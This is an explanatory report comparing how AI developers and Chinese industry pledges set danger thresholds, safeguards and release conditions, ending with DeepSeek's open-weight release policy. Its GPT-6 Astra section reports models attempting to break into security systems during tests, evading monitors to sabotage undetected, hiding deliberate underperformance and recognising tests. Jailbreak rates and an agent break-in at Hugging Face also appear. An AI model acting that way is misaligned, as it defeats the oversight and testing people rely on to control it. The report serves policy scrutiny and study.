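When a model crosses a threshold at OpenAI, staff work out how the harm could occur, considering malicious users separately from misaligned models. OpenAI might guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, or restricting access to people the company trusts. It might address misalignment by limiting what the model can do on its own or having people and other AI systems watch its actions. Staff decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach.

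All this goes into a safeguards report, with an assessment of residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. OpenAI wants any further demands to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which slightly favours release. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice.

Anthropic's main safeguards come from a package called ASL-3, named after the "AI Safety Levels" in its earlier policies. The package includes classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. It also includes rewards for outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and measures against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic first applied the package in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant biological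 threshold.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has listed the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two can differ a good deal. For models that could help a well-funded team create a new weapon as deadly as COVID-19, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the threat. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own. The company is unusually frank about what it thinks safety requires, but readers can hold it only to its own, weaker plans.

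Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. For each danger, the company must estimate the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. In principle, this allows it to accept a high risk for the sake of a large benefit. OpenAI's wording leaves less room for that, since it calls for severe risks to be "sufficiently minimized" before release.

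The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what to do next. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and oversees how staff carry it out, which gives the officer a lot of power over the company's own rules. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after it is approved. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

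If Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports. Anthropic must get outside review only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for major releases, but may redact them to protect safety or its intellectual property.

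### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the first biological level if it helped people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. This definition includes a forecast of harm, so testers have to estimate who might attack and how often, as well as what the model can do. Google DeepMind (2025) also promised to decide explicitly whether a risk is acceptable, and said it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

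In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas and combined its sections on misalignment and automated research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels and a stronger security standard. But it finds the new governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

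Meta's first framework, from February 2025, tied risks to actions more directly than most. Meta promised not to release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe, and to stop developing one that uniquely enabled a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. Its response therefore depended largely on whether a model's help was significant or also unavailable elsewhere. Meta published a safety and preparedness report on its model Muse Spark alongside its revised framework of April 2026.

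xAI has tried something the others mostly avoid, a published pass mark. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it set a condition for deployment: a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a weapon. Outsiders could check a figure like that if they had the queries. But it has the same limit as the content tests described earlier, since it counts refusals and does not measure how much the model's twentieth answer would help an attacker.

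### GPT-6 Astra, from test to release

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability, the top level of its scale, in Astra, a model still in development. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

OpenAI then gathered more evidence, which it described on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led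 by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

On this basis OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" systems, which is more than the published evidence strictly shows. The post describes successes against a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that these results would carry over to other systems. It chose the more cautious rating, but a company that wanted a lower one could have used the same wording to argue for it.

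After a Critical finding, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In practice, it tightened security in August and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, while other work continued. It had separately stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after an earlier incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

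Whether this counts as the promised halt depends on when the threshold took effect. In August OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and by the time it made the formal finding it had new safeguards in place. The standard for those safeguards is also imprecise. OpenAI wrote in its September post that they must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for the gravest kinds of attack and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself, but it gave no figures for either requirement.

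OpenAI did publish figures for some of the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the rest, OpenAI added classifiers and treated suspicious accounts more strictly. It also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and planned to give more defenders access later.

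To test whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user, OpenAI gave it very hard tasks and left security systems within reach that it might try to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. One reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

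Another safeguard is a monitoring system that checks the model's written reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Constantin puts its computing overhead at about 20%, which is considerable for a company that sells computing by the query. But the system card reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its reasoning reveals. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected, and it could hide that it was deliberately doing badly in tests. This weakens both the monitoring and the testing that comes before it, since OpenAI needs reliable test results to know what its next model can do. For such cases, the 2025 framework calls for better ways of getting a model to show its full ability, or a cautious estimate of its upper limit.

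OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after its first warning. In its September post, OpenAI attributes this belief to "we" and doesn't name the people who decided or quantify the remaining risk. Outsiders still learned which threshold the model had crossed, much of the evidence, and several weaknesses in the safeguards.

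Notebookcheck reported that Astra stayed at High in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's models are hard to place on the same scale, because Anthropic has no cyber threshold and now uses its safety levels to describe protections already in place. In February 2026, under its previous policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

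### Firm verbs and soft standards

The strength of a clause depends partly on its verb and on whether an outsider could recognise a breach. "Will" creates a duty to act, "aim to" creates a duty to try, and "may" only gives permission.

| Wording | What would break the promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | More than six months without a report |
| OpenAI: no release of a High model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized" | A release that OpenAI's own leaders considered unsafe |
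| Anthropic: "We will aim to minimize redactions" | A failure even to try |
| OpenAI: outside tests of some models "when available and feasible" | Very little, since OpenAI judges what is feasible |
| OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" | Nothing |

OpenAI's promise on High models is firmly worded, but only the company can judge whether the standard is met. Anthropic uses "will" most often for procedures, such as publishing reports, briefing the Trust and protecting staff who report breaches. For the resulting level of safety in the world, it more often writes "expect". For example, it expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on known biological weapons, but "cannot make guarantees" while attackers keep adapting. It describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of planned improvements, as "not hard commitments".

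This may simply be honest, since a company has more control over its own paperwork than over attackers. But Anthropic used to promise more about outcomes. In version 2.2, it called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. In the introduction to version 3.4, it says it will "aim to make sure that the benefits of our models exceed their costs". A company that deployed a catastrophically dangerous model without adequate safeguards would clearly have broken the older promise, but under the newer one it could reply that it had weighed the costs and misjudged them.

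A company that words its commitment precisely may choose a measure because it is easy to count, even if it misses what matters, as xAI's pass mark shows. A clause that relies on expert judgement can cover dangers nobody foresaw, but outsiders then need to know who the experts were, what evidence they saw and how sure they had to be.

### Whether the science allows more precision

That last point is central to AI Lab Watch's criticism of OpenAI's framework. The author prefers its structure to the first version's and welcomes the attention to misaligned models in internal use. But the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the author thinks the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The author also worries that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. The table of thresholds supports this at the High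 level, where a model as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a mid-career research engineer would require better security but not protection against the model itself.

The companies reply that the science of testing does not yet support fixed numbers. When Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024, it wrote that the science was "not currently mature enough" to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic says more broadly that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, so it prefers to require a strong argument for safety.

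The buffer that Anthropic could not measure was arguably worse than no number, because readers might have relied on it. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench also shows how quickly a test can stop being informative. OpenAI would have learned little from a threshold of, say, 90% on that benchmark about whether Astra could break into real systems. To find out, OpenAI had to build new tests and bring in experts.

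However, the argument explains the vague thresholds better than it explains the lack of published standards for safeguards. OpenAI's procedure requires staff to set a level of effectiveness for each safeguard and to decide beforehand which test scores count as a warning. These numbers may be crude and may change with every model, but the company still has to choose them. It could publish more of them with each release, labelled as provisional. It would have to keep some secret because they would help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding the rest.

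The immaturity of the science also doesn't justify letting company executives make the final decision. Anthropic names the people who decide, which is clearer than OpenAI's "Leadership", but one of them is the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Neither framework gives an outside reviewer the power to stop a release. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem: when developers have to argue for safety instead of meeting fixed requirements, companies may have very different standards for a good argument. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

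## How Chinese white papers and joint pledges state their commitments

Until late 2026, Chinese companies had published little comparable to the American safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. By that date, none of the three Chinese developers it grades (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) had published a safety framework. Chinese companies had made most of their public statements about AI risk in white papers and joint pledges.

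Much of a white paper is description or advice, so it contains few promises that a company could break. In 2023, for example, Alibaba recommended third-party evaluation to less capable providers, but it would break no promise if it never commissioned such an evaluation of its own models.

*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT's report on AI safety governance in industry, gives more examples of company practice. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu helped prepare it. Alibaba manages risk throughout a product's life and has compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. Tencent's Zhuque Lab built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for weaknesses, which should make it harder to break into the systems that hold a model. The AI company iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and runs simulated attacks on it. Some of these examples are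 quite specific, but none of them includes stopping a release because of a bad result.

CAICT uses OpenAI as its example of a company that decides in advance how much risk it will accept from its most advanced models. It says the second version of OpenAI's framework covers four areas, including persuasion, and allows the release only of models rated medium risk or lower. That description fits the first version better, since OpenAI had dropped persuasion by the second. Still, CAICT was clearly familiar with conditions on release, and it did not cite a Chinese one.

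The readers of a white paper may be part of the reason. Customers want to know that a service is lawful and reliable, and officials want evidence that the company follows the rules. A promise to hold back a model does little for either group and could prevent a launch. Chinese companies also answer to a regulator before they offer certain services, so they may see the decision to hold back a model as partly the state's. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticize this attitude, calling it "complete passivity" to rely entirely on government guidance for the gravest risks.

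### What the Seoul signatories promised

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 contain a condition on release. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the second international AI summit, and 16 companies were the first to sign. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight clauses under three headings.

The first five clauses are about managing risk. Under clause I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Clause II requires the company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. It must also check how close each model is to a threshold, explain how it chose each threshold, and give examples of intolerable situations. Under clause III, the company explains how it will choose safeguards,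 including protection against theft of unreleased weights.

Clause IV requires the company to set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The company may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the residual risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. Clause V requires the company to keep investing in its ability to do all of this.

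Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that enables a novice to make a nerve agent, and testers find that its new model does. The company could add filters and test again. If novices still succeeded, it would have to find better safeguards or give up the release. If no safeguards worked, it would also have to stop developing the model.

The remaining clauses concern accountability and openness. Clause VI requires the company to assign roles and enough resources. Clause VII requires it to report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The company should share the withheld details with trusted parties, such as its home government. For a Chinese signatory, that is the Chinese government, so some of its compliance could be invisible abroad. Clause VIII requires the company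 to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in its assessments.

All signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They may change their approach later, but they must say so publicly and give reasons.

Each signatory to the Seoul commitments writes its own thresholds and judges its own models, so the commitments are only as strict as each signatory makes them. The text ends with the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which helps outsiders a little. The definition of frontier AI is less helpful because it covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and a developer a few months behind the leaders could argue that its models don't qualify.

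Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. The UK government's (2024) press release on the signing emphasised China's presence. Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. According to MLex (2025), two more Chinese companies joined on 7 February 2025: MiniMax and 01.AI, a developer of open models founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. Nvidia and the American start-up Magic joined at the same time, bringing the total to 20. The Paris summit opened three days later, so the newcomers had only those three days to meet the deadline for a framework. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the 20.

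### The Chinese alliance's commitments of December 2024

Most of those absentees signed the AIIA's domestic pledge instead. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists its 17 original signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, ByteDance's cloud company Volcano Engine, and two state telecoms groups. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are on both this list and the Seoul one, while Moonshot is on neither.

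| | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Severe risks from frontier models | AI risks in general, including poisoned training data, data leaks, bias, and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots |
| Threshold | Levels of severe risk that the company would find intolerable | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Testing | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Before every release or update |
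| If the risk is too high | No further development or deployment unless the company judges that safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold | "Processes and measures" for reducing risk; no duty to stop |
| Who is responsible | The company assigns roles and resources | A designated leader and a specialised team |
| Model weights | Protection of unreleased weights against theft | "Appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases |
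| What the company publishes | A safety framework by February 2025, and reports on how it carries out the commitments | Its governance measures, and each model's abilities, limits and risks; no deadline |
| Part played by outsiders | The company explains it | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure |
| Changes | Public updates with reasons | The signatories will "improve and refine" their approach |

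The Seoul text probably influenced the Chinese one. Both sets of signatories promise to have experts test models with simulated attacks, to be open about what a model can and can't do, and to develop AI that helps with the world's big problems. Singer concludes from the similar wording that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, and sees a familiar pattern in which China starts a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. For example, China launched its own global AI governance initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

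In some respects the AIIA commitments are stricter than the Seoul ones. A designated leader is easier to hold responsible than assigned "roles", and testing before every update covers changes that a company might otherwise release untested. The clauses on data and infrastructure are also more detailed, and include encryption, regular simulated break-ins and a plan for responding to incidents. The Seoul commitments have no equivalent to the line on open-source releases, although the word "appropriate" in that line lets the company decide entirely which measures to take.

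The AIIA text, however, does not require signatories to stop. A signatory that tests a model, finds it dangerous, records the finding and releases the model anyway has arguably kept the promise on testing. It would also have to take some measures against the risk, but the pledge does not require those measures to work. The testing clause gives priority to general reasoning and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, whereas the Seoul signatories promise to test for "severe and novel threats".

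The nearest thing to a threshold is the "baseline". The Chinese phrase refers to baselines that meet practical needs, which is vague. CAICT's 2026 report uses the term for security requirements that a company sets at the design stage and applies throughout development. A company could meet all of these minimum standards of protection and still build a model that exceeds a Seoul threshold, which sets a maximum level of danger.

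Singer suggests an economic reason for omitting red lines, which might have looked too restrictive. The Chinese government wants AI to boost growth and, after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry, does not want to seem to be overregulating. CAICT's summary of the Seoul commitments fits this reading, since it includes the signatories' promise to complete specified tests before release but leaves out the thresholds and the duty to stop.

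### The 2025 revision and the pledge on agents

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and its partners released an expanded version of the alliance's pledge under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The association, a coalition that includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, had launched that February as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, has the full text in Chinese and English.

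The first five commitments stayed essentially the same. The sixth, on frontier research, now includes a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". A new seventh commitment covers international exchange on safety, public education and training to narrow the gap in access to AI.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that the revised sixth commitment no longer mentions agents or robots and doesn't define the frontier risks it refers to. The revision also drops the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the 2024 text came to saying that people might lose control of an AI system. It therefore focuses more on misuse and less on what a system might do by itself.

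The vagueness does not seem to come from ignorance. Concordia AI reports that at the session where CAICT released the text, its president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). Also during the conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets red lines and early warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The two organisations then tested 18 models against it. So the institutions behind the company pledge knew how to write a threshold, and one of them had just done so, but they did not ask the companies to adopt one.

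A separate text covered agents again a few months later. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 Chinese companies signed AIIA-led safety commitments on AI agents in early February 2026. An agent carries out tasks on a user's behalf, such as sending messages or running code, so a mistake or a hidden instruction on a web page can cause damage. The companies signed before the agent OpenClaw spread widely in China and prompted a series of official warnings that spring. The AIIA then collected best practices from the cloud companies that host such agents and ran security tests.

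The government was encouraging this kind of pledge. At the AIIA's plenary meeting on 3 February, an industry ministry official called for stronger self-regulation by industry, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). The alliance then had 1,439 member organisations. Many of them don't develop models, but 13 signatories is still a small number, and fewer than the 17 that began the general pledge.

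### Whether the signatories followed through

AI Frontiers claimed in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round of the Chinese pledge. A reader called the article highly misleading. According to the reader, the "second round" was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so nobody had signed it yet, and DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the original pledge.

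The charge about Seoul holds up for the promise to publish a framework, which is the easiest to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, covers all 20 signatories. Twelve had published a framework, though xAI's was only a draft. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. All three Chinese signatories had published nothing, and neither had Mistral, Inflection AI or Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The Chinese companies did worse as a group, but there were only three of them.

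The later records conflict on whether Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, had published its framework. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the framework as published, with implementation in progress, but the institute's 2026 index lists it as unpublished. The newer entry is more credible because it agrees with METR's list and with AI Frontiers, and because the institute's first recommendation to Z.ai is to publish a full framework. The company's chief executive, Zhang Peng, does not seem indifferent to the gravest risks. Zhang signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies in the index had signed it. Zhang's personal signature on a call for governments to act does not bind Z.ai's own releases, and in June 2026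 the company still had no rule that did.

Z.ai may still be keeping other Seoul promises, such as protecting its unreleased weights. But outsiders can't check whether it is keeping the most important one, because it hasn't published thresholds.

The July 2025 text came from CnAISDA's members and has no list of company signatories, so DeepSeek's absence from it means very little. Five companies did join that summer (Honor, Vivo, ZTE and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin), but they signed the original pledge, which DeepSeek had signed the previous December. The July text is a complete set of commitments, written as a code of conduct. The plan for CAICT to promote it through disclosures and testing with the signatories was announced separately.

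CAICT began collecting companies' disclosures in March 2025 and put them on a public website in July. By its count, 18 of the 22 signatories took part. The site presents 43 typical practices, covering matters such as safety team structure, risk baselines, attack testing methods and emergency response.

This is more follow-up than many voluntary pledges get, but Concordia AI found only brief summaries of common practices, too generic to show much about any one company. There were also fewer than the 108 entries there would have been if each of the 18 companies had described one practice under each of the six commitments. CAICT's report doesn't name the 18, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek was among them, as the reader claimed, or among the four signatories that disclosed nothing.

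No one had publicly checked the companies' accounts of their practices. In January 2026 CAICT wrote that industry could later use trials, outside partners and its own pledges to test those practices, partly to check that the companies' disclosures were true. CAICT drafted the pledge, promotes it and works closely with the signatories, so it has reasons to present the results favorably.

Even so, a company that took part can fairly claim to have kept the AIIA pledge's promise on transparency. Signatories agree to disclose their governance measures, and a short generic summary arguably does that. Such a summary would not satisfy the Seoul commitments, which require companies to set thresholds and publish what happens when a model reaches one.

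## How DeepSeek decides whether to publish a model's weights

DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but on 3 December 2026 it published a document that defines levels of danger and the conditions for stopping a release, which is roughly what the signatories had promised. DeepSeek calls the 12-page document a summary, so a fuller internal version presumably exists. In the opening, which National Business Daily (2026) reported, DeepSeek describes an internal framework that can evolve and points to growing research suggesting that the most advanced general-purpose models may already be able to cause systemic harm.

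The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. It includes models that copy or improve themselves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

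DeepSeek assesses the service it runs on its own servers separately from the weights it publishes, so approval for the service does not cover the weights.

### From test results to a release

DeepSeek first tests what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards available in the release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Cheng, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). The second test distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so from one that deceives them unprompted. A reassuring result on that test is worth less when the weights are published, because someone who downloads the model can retrain it to behave differently.

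The third question is also harder for weights, because a downloaded copy runs without the filters that DeepSeek uses on its own servers. Liu reports that DeepSeek will therefore turn those filters off when it tests each model it intends to publish. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, had just tested the company's V4 Pro model with and without the filters and found that it broke safety rules much more often without them.

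The test that Liu and Cheng describe removes only the service's filters. It leaves in place the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model, but a determined user can remove those with further training. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, it has more reason than OpenAI to test a version that almost never refuses.

The company then combines the results with a model of how harm could occur. For each harm, it records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the AI model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk.

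DeepSeek also gives the model a level in each area by comparing it with other companies' models. A model that is mediocre overall can therefore reach the top level for one dangerous skill (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

| Level in one area | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
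| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models behind controlled access | A red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without filters; consideration of a staged release; explicit approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading models behind controlled access | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, recorded internally; approval by the ethics committee |

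In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close the remaining risk comes to a level it considers intolerable. At L2, the company must carry out this analysis and meet the other conditions. At L3, the weights stay private unless whoever wants to publish them can use the analysis to show a margin between the remaining risk and that level.

Accounts of the policy differ on what DeepSeek compares. Liu and Yicai Global describe the levels in terms of ability, while Cheng describes L1 in terms of risk. The difference matters because a weaker model with poor safeguards can be more dangerous than a stronger one with better safeguards. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) makes this point about V4 Pro, whose dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every area tested. If DeepSeek compares only ability, V4 Pro would probably be L1 in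 every area, and none of the stricter conditions would apply.

Some of the safeguards are also weaker for released weights than they first appear. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can still work after a release, because the model never learns it. But DeepSeek also counts its licences and acceptable-use terms as a safeguard, and says they cover the harms the policy names. It publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which does not restrict what people use the model for. After a release, DeepSeek will monitor public reports and research and take feedback, so it can learn about problems, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

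The ethics committee approves releases and oversees the whole policy. It must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. China's rules on ethics review also set a minimum of seven members. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. That should make it harder for a product manager to soften a bad result, though product and model staff also sit on the committee that approves releases.

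If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. According to Phoenix Tech (2026), DeepSeek can then pause the release, switch to a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability.

### What the public will see

Every general-purpose model DeepSeek releases will have a model card, and some will have a technical report too. Most of the required contents are standard: the model's size and design, its intended uses and known limits, its licence, and a description of the training data and how DeepSeek handled personal information in it. The new requirement is a statement confirming that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy. The statement must list the risk areas covered, summarise the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the main conclusions and the reasons for the release.

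Outsiders will be able to check whether this statement exists and object if the reasons are weak. The decision itself will be harder to check, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and, as ChinaTechNews notes, has not promised to publish its full analyses of the safety margin. Readers may therefore learn why DeepSeek believes an L3 model has a safety margin, but not how large the margin is. Cheng lists quantifying the margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve.

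### A model with one dangerous skill

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is weaker than the best open-weight models in chemistry and biology, manipulation, and loss of control, but matches the leading closed models at cyberattacks. It would be L1 in the first three areas and L3 in cyberattacks.

DeepSeek decides whether to publish the weights based on the L3 rating. The three low ratings don't offset it, because DeepSeek can't publish the model's knowledge of chemistry while withholding its knowledge of hacking.

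Suppose testers send the model 100 requests for help with an attack. On the hosted service, the filters and the model's refusals together stop 97. With the filters off, the model refuses only 70. DeepSeek might find three failures acceptable on a service where it can watch accounts, block users and fix the filters quickly. Published weights come without those filters, so DeepSeek has to judge their release by the 30 failures and by what a user could do after training the model not to refuse.

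DeepSeek next compares the model with its red line. Suppose the red line is the ability to take over a well-defended company network without an expert's help, and in trials the model completes four of the six stages of such an attack before getting stuck. DeepSeek has to decide whether that margin is enough, because better software around the model, or a few months of work by people who have downloaded it, might enable it to complete the other two. If the ethics committee accepts the margin, DeepSeek records it and can publish the weights. If not, DeepSeek keeps the weights on its servers while engineers try to reduce the risk, for example by training a version without the hacking skill, which they would have to test again.

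Meanwhile, the hosted service could go ahead, because the L3 restriction concerns weights and neither Liu nor Cheng describes an extra L3 condition for the service. It is unclear whether the committee would also have to approve the service, since Cheng lists committee approval as a condition of L2 in general, whereas Liu ties it to publishing weights. The general rule against releases with unacceptable risk would apply either way.

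If DeepSeek withheld the weights of its strongest model, users abroad might be able to reach that model only through DeepSeek's servers and have only an older or weaker one to run themselves. A hospital that chose DeepSeek because patient data never had to leave the building would be limited to the older model. DeepSeek gives local control of data as one of its reasons for preferring to publish weights.

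### A threshold that moves with other companies' models

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies have released, so a model's level can fall even if the model doesn't change. For example, a DeepSeek model that scores 70 out of 100 on a hypothetical cyberattack test could move to a lower level after other companies release new models, even though it still scores 70.

| Month | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Level of the DeepSeek model |
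|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50 | 65 | L3 |
| June | 50 | 80 | L2 |
| September | 75 | 80 | L1 |

In March, DeepSeek would need to show a safety margin before publishing the model's weights. By September, it could publish them after an ordinary assessment, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though the model could do just as much damage.

The argument for this approach is that a decision to publish can change only the added risk. If a model that scores 75 is already on thousands of computers, a competent attacker has little reason to want one that scores 70. Withholding the weaker model would keep it from researchers and businesses while preventing very little harm. Comparing two models is also easier than judging absolute danger, because testers can run both on the same tasks. Outsiders can repeat the comparison once the weights are public. The approach also means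 that the committee doesn't have to review every small model that is far behind the leading ones.

This argument works better for the line between L1 and L2 than for the one between L2 and L3. In the example, the model fell from L3 to L2 in June because a closed model improved. Nobody could download the closed model, and its developer could filter its answers and ban attackers, so it did little to reduce the extra help that an attacker would get from DeepSeek's weights. The downgrade is partly defensible because security teams could use the stronger closed model to find and fix flaws before the weaker one became public. But that depends on how many defenders had access to it and how quickly they worked, which a comparison of scores doesn't measure.

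Even at the lower threshold, a second model can add more risk than its rank suggests. A model with a lower overall score might still be cheaper to run, easier to retrain or better at one step of an attack. The risk from several such releases could also add up. DeepSeek's record of each model's cumulative contribution might help it account for these risks, but only if the company gives the record real weight when the comparison with rivals suggests little added risk.

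Incentives are another problem. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues' concern about companies that measure risk against their competitors applies directly to DeepSeek. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, one of the models that Concordia AI compared with V4 Pro. That release may have raised DeepSeek's threshold for L2 without DeepSeek taking any risk itself. A company that finds its model at L2 or L3 can sometimes wait for a competitor to publish a stronger one. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem by defining abilities against fixed baselines.

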